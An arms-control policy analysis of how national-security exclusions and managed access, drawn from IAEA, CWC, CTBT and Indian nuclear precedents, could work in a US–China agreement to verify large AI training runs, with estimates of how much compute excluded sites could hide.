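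Article 1.b lets the United States exclude the protocol wherever applying it would give inspectors access to an activity of "direct national security significance", or to any place or information "associated with" that activity. Article 1.c lets it admit inspectors to such places under managed access instead. The word "associated" arguably extends the exclusion to a whole building when only one room holds a classified project.

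The State Department's analysis of the protocol, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), claims "sole discretion" for the United States over whether and how to invoke the exclusion. Within the government, the department or agency whose activity is at stake decides. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States*, by Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2009), adds that the United States doesn't have to justify its decision to the IAEA or to other countries. In theory, they write, it could use the clause to block this kind of access entirely.

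Washington's discretion comes from its own interpretation of Article 1.b, which the wording doesn't require. The article contains no phrase such as "which it considers necessary", and whether a visit would expose a defence activity is a question of fact that an outsider could in principle judge. Nobody in the arrangement has had much reason to contest Washington's interpretation.

The exclusion also changes what counts as a complete declaration. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, an undeclared nuclear plant is evidence of cheating. The United States, however, told the IAEA to judge completeness only within the civil activities it has to report, so a US facility missing from the list is not in itself evidence of cheating. The same clause in an AI agreement would make it less useful to compare chip inventories with sales records, because any chips missing from the inventory might be lawfully excluded.

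The IAEA can accept national-security exclusions in the United States because the NPT allows the country to have nuclear weapons. According to the State Department's analysis, the protocol contains no disarmament commitments, and the agency "knows and accepts" that there will be undeclared American activities. Susan Burk, then the acting assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, testified to the Senate that inspections in the United States serve a primarily symbolic purpose (Burk 2004, *U.S.-IAEA Additional Protocol*).

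China would join the reference agreement largely to learn about runs by or for the American agencies that would invoke the exclusion, and the United States would join largely to learn about the equivalent Chinese runs. Article 1.b comes from a setting where the hidden activity didn't affect compliance. If negotiators copied it into an AI agreement between rivals, the hidden activity might be the main source of doubt about compliance.

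The precedent is better evidence that such a clause helps win consent. When President George W. Bush sent the protocol to the Senate, he said it was compatible with national security because of the rights to exclude and to manage access. The State Department also says that many non-nuclear-weapon states accepted the protocol early because the United States had signed it. Both claims come from a government promoting its own treaty, but they fit the record of 1967.

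### From a right to a prohibition

In 2006, Congress passed the law that puts the protocol into effect. Section 8161 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, forbids officials to declare to the IAEA, or open to its inspectors, any current or former Defense or Energy Department site that has direct national security significance. The protocol gave the United States a right to exclude such sites, and the statute requires officials to exclude any site they judge to have that significance. A president who wanted to open one as a gesture of goodwill would have to argue that it lacked that significance or ask Congress to change the law.

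The section uses all four kinds of exclusion. It names two departments and the places they own, and it ties the ban to a site's security significance, which depends on the activity there. It also withholds information about the two departments' activities and classified information in general.

Congress was even stricter about environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect material that may carry traces of nuclear work. The president must first determine that the sampling is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state, and that it will expose nothing of direct national security significance. Under the law, setting a good example does not make sampling necessary, even though setting an example was the purpose of the American offer.

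The law provides some domestic oversight. The president must send Congress the list of sites at least 60 days before declaring them, with reasons for each site added or removed, and must certify that every agency with a security interest in a site has examined it. Congress gets no explanation for a site that never appears on the list. Government personnel must accompany IAEA inspectors at all times, and the president must have officials reassess the security risks at inspected sites at least every five years.

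Many sensitive sites belong to companies that work for the Defense Department. The department's contracting rules, in DFARS's *National security exclusion*, set out what happens when such a company learns that it has to report an activity under the protocol:

1. The company notifies the Defense Department official who manages its programme.
2. The manager may carry out a security assessment to determine whether the IAEA can have access, and by what means.
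3. Alternatively, the manager may send a written justification for excluding the site to the office that handles treaties in that part of the department.

Under the rules, officials are to consider former activities as well as current ones, so a site may remain closed after the secret work has ended. Someone has to write down a reason, but it goes to another office of the same department. The programme manager is held responsible if the secret leaks but is little affected if the IAEA sees less than it could, so there is reason to expect managers to use the third step freely.

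### How many facilities inspectors visited

The United States' list of eligible facilities contained more than 200 when it was submitted in 1980 and more than 250 by 2004. According to Burk, the IAEA had inspected 17 of them, or about 7%, in over two decades, and never more than five in one year. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, the agency would have been required to inspect them all.

The exclusion does not explain these low numbers, because all 250 facilities had passed the American security review. The IAEA did not select most of them for inspection. It selected two power reactors and one fuel plant in 1981 and replaced them with others roughly every two years until 1988. In 1993 it stopped inspecting in the United States because it was short of money. It resumed the following year at the request of the United States, which offered for inspection nuclear material that its weapons programme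 no longer needed and agreed to pay for the inspections. The Senate committee quotes the government as saying that the United States had requested every inspection since 1993.

Inspectors with limited budgets go where they might find something. An AI agreement would give both sides a stronger reason to inspect, since each would be looking for violations, so the 7% figure is a poor guide to how often inspectors would visit. It does show that a state can formally open hundreds of sites to inspection while inspectors visit only a handful.

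### China lists what is open

China announced in 1985 that it would place "some of its civilian nuclear installations" under IAEA inspection, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. The agreement, which the IAEA published as *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), likewise covers only material in peaceful nuclear facilities that China designates. China submits the list and may add or remove facilities as it sees fit.

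The American agreement covers all facilities except those connected with security, while the Chinese agreement covers only those that China chooses. The practical difference may be small, since both governments control their own lists. Legally, though, a critic could argue that a facility missing from the American list has no direct national security significance. That argument isn't available against China because its agreement sets no standard for leaving a facility off.

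Other clauses reflect the agreements' different purposes. According to the American text, the offer is meant to show other countries that inspections will not put them at a commercial disadvantage, and the text requires the same procedures as in non-nuclear-weapon states. China, which had not yet joined the NPT, described its aim as promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy worldwide, and its text requires only the procedures set out in the agreement. China may withdraw material from inspection by notifying the IAEA. If both sides agree, a dispute can go to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. But the arbitrators would have little basis to fault China for not designating a facility, because the agreement does not commit China to designating any.

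Under IAEA rules, a non-nuclear-weapon state that concludes an additional protocol must accept every provision of the model protocol, while states with voluntary offers may choose the measures they want. China, whose protocol has been in force since 2002, chose few measures. Uribe and colleagues found that its protocol limits reporting to work done for or with non-nuclear-weapon states and omits all the articles that give inspectors access to sites. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024) also finds that neither the Chinese nor the Russian protocol lets inspectors enter any facility.

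Russia's protocol has a clause like Article 1.b, with a wider test that also covers harm to the "national interest". China's has no such clause and does not need one, because it gives inspectors no access. The British and French protocols have no security exclusion either, but they apply only where an activity is linked to a non-nuclear-weapon state. An agreement can therefore protect military secrets without mentioning national security, so someone comparing AI proposals needs to read the definitions and the scope before looking for the exclusion.

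The broader text has not always led to more inspection. Hiroshima for Peace lists three facilities under IAEA inspection in China (a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant) and one in the United States (a storage facility).

### Reviewing a self-judging clause

A clause that leaves a decision to the state can still be open to some review. The leading example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which allows a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The action must also fit one of three descriptions, one of which is that it is taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

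Russia relied on this clause after it restricted Ukrainian goods travelling across its territory to Central Asia. Ukraine complained to the WTO in 2016. Russia argued that it alone could judge its security needs and that the WTO panel had no jurisdiction. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that a panel could not review such a decision. In its 2019 report, *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, the panel rejected that argument but found that Russia had met the conditions for using the clause.

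The panel separated what a state may decide for itself from what others may check:

- Whether there was an emergency in international relations was a question of fact for the panel. It found one in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine since 2014.
- Russia could define its own essential security interests, but it had to do so in good faith and explain them well enough to show that they were genuine.
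- Russia could decide which measures were necessary, as long as it was not implausible that they protected those interests.

Reviewers could apply the same method to a data centre that a state had closed to inspectors. They would establish whether defence or intelligence work took place there, ask the state to describe in general terms what it was protecting, and check whether closing that much of the building plausibly served that purpose. Reviewers would reject the closure of a whole campus to protect one small project, but they would probably accept most claims about real military sites.

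It would also face two difficulties that the trade panel largely avoided. First, the conflict between Russia and Ukraine was public knowledge, whereas the facts about a closed data centre would be secret, and each government would have to trust the reviewers with them. Second, the Russian case took about two and a half years from complaint to report, long enough for sixteen consecutive 58-day runs, so review of an AI exclusion would have to take place before the exclusion began or finish within a few weeks.

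The United States may not accept any outside review. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected its security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium in several cases, including one brought by China. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to second-guess its security decisions. It then appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which had been unable to hear new cases since 2019, so the rulings never took effect. China's complaint shows that Beijing will use outside review when another country's security claim hurts its exporters, but not that it would accept review of its own military sites.

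### Exclusions in existing AI rules

The main international AI rules already leave out defence and national security, though in different ways. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation uses them. The exemption depends on the activity, so a private company that builds a system solely for an army is exempt. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. Under the Act's recitals, which explain how to read the articles, a system marketed for both civilian and military use stays under the rules, and a military system comes under them if someone later uses it for civilian purposes.

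The Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States signed in September 2024, treats defence and national security separately. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence altogether. It also lets a party choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. Critics can cite that condition, but the article doesn't provide a body to decide whether a party has met it.

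The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 with a mandate limited to the non-military domain, so no government has to invoke an exclusion to keep military AI out of the panel's work.

These texts show what drafters of AI rules have so far been willing to exclude, and lawyers working on an inspection agreement would probably start from similar wording. But the texts are weak evidence of what rivals would accept in an agreement about strategic danger. The AI Act can do much to protect people in Europe from harmful products and uses without covering armies. An agreement meant to warn each government about the other's largest training runs would be far less useful if it excluded the armed forces.

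### Three hard cases

Suppose a commercial laboratory with 10,000 chips has a defence contract that uses 500 of them. An exclusion by owner doesn't apply, because the laboratory owns the chips. An exclusion by activity covers only the work on those 500 chips. The American formula, which extends to "associated" locations, could cover the whole building. Over 90 days, the 500 chips supply about 1.1 million chip-hours, less than a sixth of what a run at the threshold needs, while the whole building could complete three such runs.

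In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A clause that excluded every company with a defence contract would have exempted much of American frontier AI development from inspection. A workable definition would cover only the work done under the contract, not the whole company, and would require the laboratory to keep that work on identified chips. Someone would still have to check that nothing else ran on those chips, and a Defense Department programme manager would be poorly suited to do so.

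Some commercial clouds include classified regions. Amazon, for example, runs separate regions for secret and top-secret American government work, cut off from its public services. Amazon owns the hardware but the government controls what happens on it, so an exclusion based on ownership fails here too. One based on location fits better, because the region has a physical boundary, but inspectors couldn't follow hardware across it. If Amazon moved a thousand servers from an ordinary data centre into the classified region, inspectors would see only that the servers had left.

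The nuclear agreements offer a partial remedy. China may withdraw material from an inspected facility but must notify the IAEA. An AI agreement could require a state to report how many chips entered an excluded region and when. Inspectors would then know roughly how much compute was excluded, but not what it was used for. A government might object that this number is itself secret, but negotiators would then at least know what the dispute was about.

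The hardest of the three cases is a civilian model that an intelligence agency later adapts. Suppose a company declares a large training run, inspectors confirm it, and a year later the agency copies the weights and trains the model further on secret data. If the further training is small enough to fall below the threshold, the agency has nothing to declare and doesn't need an exclusion. It may still want one for the records of the original run, because they help a rival estimate what the secret version can do. But if an agency's later use of a model could close the earlier records to inspectors, a state could remove any successful model from inspection by giving an intelligence agency a copy. The agreement would therefore have to fix a run's status permanently when the run begins.

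That rule doesn't settle what happens when the further training is large. Suppose the company uses 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold, and the agency adds another 0.8 × 10^25 at an excluded site. The finished model has used 1.6 × 10^25, well above the threshold, but neither stage required a declaration by itself. Negotiators could define a run to include all the training that went into a model, but inspectors still couldn't see the second stage, and only the agency could calculate the total.

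## How much AI development a military exclusion could hide

An exclusion can hide as much training as the chips behind it can do. Negotiators can estimate that amount without entering the building if they know roughly how many chips it holds, how fast the chips are and how long they could run:

chips needed = FLOP of the run / (peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

### From chips to training runs

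The chip assumed so far, with 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation, is roughly Nvidia's H100, which many data centres use. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, one such chip contributes 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6, or about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, so reaching the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in that time takes about 3,200 chips. An exclusion that covers 3,200 chips could hide one undeclared run every three months. One that covers 100,000 could hide about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time, enough for one very large run or 31 runs at the threshold.

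Faster chips and longer runs lower the number needed:

| Chip and length of run | FLOP from one chip | Chips needed for 10^25 FLOP | FLOP from 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-class, 90 days | 3.1 × 10^21 | 3,200 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| H100-class, one year | 1.3 × 10^22 | 790 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Newer chip, 90 days | 7.8 × 10^21 | 1,300 | 7.8 × 10^26 |
| Newer chip, one year | 3.2 × 10^22 | 320 | 3.2 × 10^27 |

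The calculation for the newer chip assumes 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in training, which is roughly right for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Advertised speeds are much higher. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* reports 2,200 exaflops (2.2 × 10^21 operations a second) for 110,000 Blackwell chips, but warns that the number needs decoding. That is 2 × 10^16 per chip, twenty times the H100 figure. Chipmakers usually reach such speeds by counting arithmetic on very short, imprecise numbers, and most training needs more precision. At the advertised speed, 40 chips could complete a threshold run in a year, compared with 320 at the assumed speed, so an agreement would have to specify which kind of arithmetic it counts.

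Most of the proposed monitoring would also miss a year-long run on 320 chips. Baker and colleagues, for example, design their verification methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Developers seldom spend a year on one training run, because a competitor with more chips would overtake them before they finished. But a government whose main aim was to avoid a declaration might accept the delay.

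The largest training runs in 2024 were at about the threshold. If frontier training compute has kept doubling every six months since then, a leading run in 2026 takes about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which requires 51,000 H100-class chips or 21,000 of the newer chips running for 90 days. A small exclusion can therefore hide a model that would have led the field two years ago, but only a large one can hide a model that leads it now. A government that worries more about the older level of capability will insist on a smaller exclusion.

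Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed, because a given capability takes less computation. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. If, for illustration, it halved the compute needed every year, a model that once took 10^25 FLOP would take 1.25 × 10^24 after three years, and 400 H100-class chips could train it in 90 days. With the newer chips, 160 would be enough. The run would also be far below the threshold. Negotiators would have to lower both the threshold and any limit on excluded chips every few years, and armed forces that had built up to the old limit would resist.

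### What is public about government compute

The largest government machines in the United States with published chip counts belong to the Energy Department, which also maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two systems for Argonne National Laboratory: Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell chips, and Equinox, with 10,000. Scientists there will use them to train frontier models for open science, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* (2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory is getting two others, Mission and Vision, for nuclear security work, but Nuclear News doesn't give their chip counts. An exclusion for everything the department owns would keep inspectors out of Solstice as well as the Los Alamos machines.

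Classified cloud computing may be larger still. Amazon plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI data centres for the US government, with construction starting in 2026. These would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its top-secret and secret regions and GovCloud, which handles sensitive but unclassified work. Amazon has not said how it will divide the capacity among them. On the rough assumption that each chip takes 2 kilowatts, including cooling, 1.3 gigawatts could run 650,000 chips. One percent of those, or 6,500 chips, would be enough for five threshold runs in 90 days.

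The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies are more recent and less informative. In May 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, agreed to deploy their most advanced AI on the department's classified networks, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), it was not clear how the department would use the tools. In a letter to the department that July, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the department had not told Congress or the public how it would use them. Warren opposes much of what the Pentagon is doing with AI, but neutral accounts don't give chip numbers either. The agreements put frontier models and possibly many more chips behind a classified boundary, but they aren't evidence that the military trains large models, because deploying a finished model involves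 inference rather than training.

Some military work may also run on contractors' computers. Help Net Security names three partnerships between defence contractors and AI developers: Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta.

The openly acknowledged machines on military sites are much smaller. *NPS Launches First NVIDIA DGX GB300 AI Supercomputer in U.S. Military* (Watkins, 2026) describes one at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Nvidia's standard version has 72 chips and would need more than four years to complete a threshold run.

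For China, the best public evidence comes from purchase requests by the People's Liberation Army (PLA). McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reviews thousands of AI-related procurement documents and identifies hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. The specific examples are small. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, which would take fifty years to complete a threshold run. A July 2024 request was for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer cluster whose supplier could provide Nvidia's older V100 or A100 chips. A core-hour normally means an hour on one processor core, which is much less computation than an hour on a whole AI chip. Even if each core-hour were an hour on an A100, which has about a third of the H100's speed, the total would be less than half a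 threshold run.

| Publicly reported compute | Threshold runs it could complete in 90 days | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Solstice | 78 | Whether an exclusion would cover it |
| Equinox | 8 | Whether an exclusion would cover it |
| Mission and Vision | Cannot be estimated | Number of AI chips |
| Amazon's planned government regions | About 500, if AI chips used all the power | Classified share, type of chips, completion dates |
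| Pentagon agreements with eight companies | Cannot be estimated | Number of chips, and whether any training takes place |
| PLA request for sixteen H100s | 0.005 | Whether the laboratory received them |
| Other PLA and Chinese intelligence compute | Cannot be estimated | Nearly everything |

The table can't show which country has more military compute, because the American entries are mostly announcements of large future projects, while the Chinese ones are single purchase requests that the PLA chose to publish. McFaul and Bresnick, who argue for tighter export controls, say they can't assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips from their documents. Secret purchases would presumably not appear in such documents, and many of the published requests require domestic technology.

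### Displacement

Current military use is also a poor guide to what an exclusion would hide once the agreement applied. To the best of McFaul and Bresnick's knowledge, China's leading commercial laboratories train the country's most capable models, and the PLA adapts models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. As long as that remains true, inspectors at commercial data centres would see most of the important training, and an exclusion for the armed forces would mainly hide how they use the resulting models.

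An agreement gives governments a reason to move training runs they don't want to declare to sites that inspectors may not enter. This is called displacement. Engineers can write the code and prepare the data at a commercial laboratory, take both to an excluded site, train the model there, and carry the weights out on a drive. No chips have to move between the sites, and inspectors at the commercial laboratory would find only that some engineers were away.

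Displacement can also happen when an army moves routine work out of the exclusion to free chips for training. Suppose an army has 10,000 excluded H100-class chips and uses 8,000 of them to translate documents and analyse images. The other 2,000 could supply 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which is not enough for a threshold run. If the army then moves part of its routine work to a commercial cloud and frees another 5,000 chips, it has 7,000 for training, enough for two runs. The inspectors at the commercial cloud see ordinary inference for a paying customer and have no reason to object. A limit on exclusions therefore has to count all the chips behind the boundary, including those that the owner says are in use for something else.

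A similar problem arose when the United States agreed to reopen civilian nuclear trade with India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. India was short of uranium, so importing fuel for its inspected reactors would free domestic uranium for its uninspected ones, even if all the imported uranium stayed in civilian use. *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) estimated how much additional weapon-grade plutonium India could then make in the uninspected reactors.

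A military exclusion matters more when military and commercial work share a cluster. If the military work has its own building, the exclusion can hide no more than that building's chips can do. In a shared cluster, the exclusion covers a share of the chip-hours, and the operator has to say how large that share is. For example, the owner of a commercial cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips might attribute 5% of its work to a defence contract when the true figure is 1.8%. The other 3.2% could go to an undeclared run, which would reach the threshold in 90 days. To detect this, inspectors would have to measure the military share to within about three percentage points without looking at the military work.

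### Separating the buildings

The obvious response is to require military work to have its own buildings, chips and network. India attempted something similar with its reactors. Its plan for dividing its nuclear programme, *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (Ministry of External Affairs, March 2006), offered to place 14 of its 22 thermal power reactors, counting those under construction, under IAEA inspection by 2014. Four of the 14 were already under inspection. The offer would raise the inspected share of thermal reactor capacity from 19% to 65%.

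These figures measure electricity, but the concern was plutonium for weapons. India kept eight ordinary heavy-water reactors outside inspection, along with its fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. Ahmed (2017), in *India's Nuclear Exceptionalism*, cites an estimate that five planned breeders could make 700 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, twenty times the country's existing capacity. By the end of 2014, India had made about 590 kilograms in total. When Ahmed wrote, the first of these breeders had not started and the other four were still being designed.

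The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that, according to American nonproliferation experts, the credibility of such a plan depends on the types of facilities as well as their number. The same applies to chips. A government could open 90% of its chips to inspectors but exclude the one cluster with the fast internal links that large training runs need.

The line between India's civilian and military facilities was also less clear than the two lists suggest. The government described its weapons programme as an offshoot of its nuclear power research, within a larger programme that had never distinguished between the two. Robertson and Carlson, in *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, found that the plan had produced three groups of facilities: inspected civilian ones, uninspected civilian ones and military ones. Some of the civilian facilities could still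 add to India's stock of uninspected weapons-usable material, in certain cases while under the inspection agreement. AI developers that use the same models and staff to serve armies and consumers would be at least as hard to divide.

Under the plan, India also left a facility off the civilian list if it stood in a "larger hub of strategic significance", even if it did no strategic work itself. An AI agreement with the same criterion could exempt a good deal of commercial computing. In November 2026 the US Army offered land at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, to developers of commercial data centres (Wilkins 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). A data centre there could be exempt because of its location, even if it served ordinary customers. Governments can also invoke national security for data centres outside bases. In a lawsuit over pollution from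 data centres in Mississippi, the Justice Department argued that national security required them (Terrill 2026, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*).

India kept the sole right to decide which future reactors were civilian, so it could add reactors to either its civilian or its military programme. But it agreed to keep its civilian facilities under inspection permanently, a useful restriction that the American and Chinese nuclear agreements lack. If an AI agreement copied this rule, a government could build new military data centres but could not convert an inspected one to military use.

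India's plan is a weak guide to how tightly an agreement could bind an unwilling government, because both sides had agreed that the plan wouldn't constrain India's weapons programme. Its purpose was to prevent foreign help for civilian reactors from contributing to weapons. In a US–China agreement, the boundary would also have to limit what happened on the military side.

### Limiting the size of what is closed

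A state with separate military buildings could keep adding more. The agreement could prevent this with a closed list of excluded sites, so that any AI chips that inspectors found at an unlisted military site would be a violation. Chips missing from an inventory would then be suspicious again. However, the state could still expand the listed sites.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty limits how much land a state can restrict during an inspection. If monitoring stations detected a possible nuclear explosion, inspectors could search the surrounding land, and the inspected state could declare parts of it "restricted-access sites". The treaty's protocol (CTBTO, 2023) limits each site to 4 square kilometres and all sites together to 50 square kilometres. The inspection area itself may not exceed 1,000 square kilometres, according to an analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website.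 A state could therefore restrict up to 5% of an inspection area of the maximum size.

Inspectors also keep some rights around a restricted site:

- They may place equipment right up to its boundary and look at all the open ground inside.
- Neighbouring sites must be at least 20 metres apart.
- If inspectors credibly show the state that they can't complete their task from outside, some of them may go in for specific tasks, while the state covers unrelated equipment.

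The inspected state makes the final decision on access. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to meet the inspectors' needs by other means. Nobody has used these rules in a real inspection, because the treaty has not entered into force.

Area limits make sense for nuclear tests because instruments at the boundary can detect the aftershocks of an underground explosion and any radioactive gas that leaks from it. A data centre's power use and heat show that its computers are running, but not what they are running. Four square kilometres is also far more space than a data centre needs to hold thousands of chips. With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, 3,200 chips fill a hundred racks, which fit in one large room.

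The 20-metre gap would achieve even less. It lets inspectors walk around a site, but chips on both sides could be connected by cable and train one model. The test-ban limits also apply separately to each inspection, because inspectors are looking for one explosion in one place. Excluded compute adds up across a country, so an AI agreement would need a national limit as well as one for each site, both measured in processing capacity.

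### Counting chips at the boundary

A cap on the number of excluded chips is simpler to write but goes out of date quickly. Three thousand H100-class chips supply 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, just below the threshold. Replacing them one for one with newer chips would raise the total to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A cap on total FLOP per second avoids this problem because it counts each newer chip as 2.5 H100s.

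A cap on military compute cannot rule out a threshold training run, because a smaller cluster can run for longer, but it does set a minimum time for the run. For a run of 10^25 FLOP to take at least a year, the cap would have to be about 790 H100-equivalents for the whole country, which neither the American nor the Chinese armed forces are likely to accept. With a cap of 10,000, that run would take 29 days, but a run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated frontier of 2026, would take 15 months. A cap that the two governments might agree to would therefore do little against smaller hidden runs but could slow a secret attempt to match the leading models. Verifying it would require at least the monitoring that Help Net Security suggests, in which inspectors would track how much compute each country uses for military AI, as they now track nuclear material.

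Inspectors could check a cap on the AI chips at an excluded site by monitoring its gate, as Americans once did at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk. They would record every chip that entered or left and add the difference to the starting stock. To establish that starting stock, the state could allow a single supervised count of the chips already installed or declare a number that inspectors would have to take on trust. Because chips are much smaller than missiles, inspectors would have to open or scan any delivery large enough to contain a server, including deliveries of other secret equipment.

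Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory or from a first declaration. Inspectors would then estimate the excluded stock by subtracting the chips at open sites and the scrapped chips from the tracked total. In a country with a million H100-class chips, a 1% error in that estimate is 10,000 chips, enough for three threshold runs in 90 days. The method also misses smuggled chips, and it would require monitoring Chinese chip factories, whose output matters more as Chinese laboratories turn to domestic processors.

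Scher and Thiergart also propose that chips report their own location, which a chip can demonstrate by how quickly it answers servers around the world. The chip could reveal only a general area, so inspectors might learn that it was on a listed base without learning which building it was in. This method's security depends on a secret key inside each chip, and someone who extracted the key could fake the location. Chips on a classified network would also have to answer outside signals, which the network's owners would probably refuse.

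A gate count covers only the hardware that enters a site. In 2024, a PLA unit sought to rent time on a supplier's computing cluster. If the agreement excluded such rented work from inspection, the agency could use far more compute than the hardware counted at its gate could provide.

### Power, heat and the view from outside

A limit on an excluded building's power supply is easier to monitor than a limit on chip deliveries. If an H100-class chip takes 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 3,200 of them need about 4.8 megawatts. The agreement could cap the building's supply at that level, meter the line and restrict the size of the cooling plant. But newer chips do more work per watt. If each takes 2 kilowatts, the same supply runs 2,400 of them, enough for nearly two threshold runs in 90 days. The power limit would therefore need regular revision, just as a cap on chips would.

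A meter also measures only the power on the line it is attached to. The Army is offering land at nine bases for projects that include their own power plants, and Wilkins reports that it won't consider proposals for a data centre alone. Inspectors would have to meter the generators too, and then separate the data centre's use from the rest of the base's. Large bases use many megawatts for ordinary purposes, so a few more could go unnoticed.

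Satellites can observe construction, cooling equipment and new power lines without anyone's permission. A government would struggle to hide anything on the scale of Amazon's 1.3-gigawatt expansion, but a 5-megawatt data centre can look like a warehouse. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to other methods, and Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips partly because hidden data centres may be hard to find. Outside observation is therefore better at detecting a large build-up inside an exclusion than a single run at the threshold.

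The remaining sources are people. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage. All three can provide information from inside a building that inspectors may not enter, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. Whistleblowing, for instance, depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A training run on a few thousand chips may need only a small team, and at an excluded site everyone on that team would have a security clearance and could go to prison for talking to an inspector.

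## Managed access, step by step

Satellites, power meters and gate counts can only monitor a closed building from outside. Under managed access, inspectors go inside, but the host (the government whose site it is) may cover a machine, clear a desk or keep a door shut. Each time it does, it must give the inspectors some other evidence that what it is hiding isn't a violation.

Under managed access, a defence ministry can stop inspectors from reading what is on its racks (the cabinets that hold the servers), but it must still show that the racks were not used in a forbidden run. An exclusion carries no such duty. The value of managed access therefore depends on how firmly the agreement binds the host to that duty.

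### The chemical weapons rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out managed access in most detail for challenge inspections. The rules are in Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the text. The host can argue about almost everything, but each argument has a deadline:

| Step | Latest time |
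|---|---|
| The host learns which site inspectors want to visit | 12 hours before they arrive in the country |
| The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after they arrive |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter | 36 hours after they arrive |
| The host lets them inside | 108 hours after they arrive |
| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |

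The perimeter is the line around the area that inspectors may enter. The government requesting the inspection draws it on a site diagram, at least 10 metres outside any building and without cutting through an existing security fence. The host may propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole requested area. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's line becomes final. The host must still give access within the original line, so it mostly gains time by disputing it. Five days can pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry.

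In the meantime, inspectors may photograph and log vehicles leaving the site, and take air and soil samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. Sampling is useful at a chemical plant, which may leave traces of what it made, but not at a data centre.

Once inspectors are inside, the host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers;
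- log off computers and turn off devices that indicate data;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether banned or controlled chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present;
- ask inspectors to choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms in a sensitive building, instead of seeing them all, which the annex calls random selective access;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

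The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking account of any constitutional rules on property and searches. It may take the measures necessary to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. Wherever it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern by other means. For instance, it could lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The host decides whether to lift the cover. It can therefore end up refusing access to a particular room, but not to the site as a whole.

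Most declared facilities must admit inspectors much sooner. The host must bring inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours of their arrival, and the briefing before entry may take no more than three hours, so inspectors can enter within 27 hours instead of 108. Some facilities also have agreements, negotiated in advance, that specify where inspectors may go. An AI agreement could use both shorter deadlines and pre-negotiated facility agreements, because most large data centres would already be declared.

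### What nuclear negotiators agreed to protect

Article 7 of the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol, the 1997 text that gave inspectors access to more places, lets a state ask for managed access to keep information useful for making nuclear weapons from spreading, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercially sensitive information. The arrangements must not prevent the agency from doing what is needed to give "credible assurance" that the location holds no undeclared nuclear material or activities. National security is not one of the grounds, but the United States obtained a separate right to managed access for it in Article 1.c of its own protocol.

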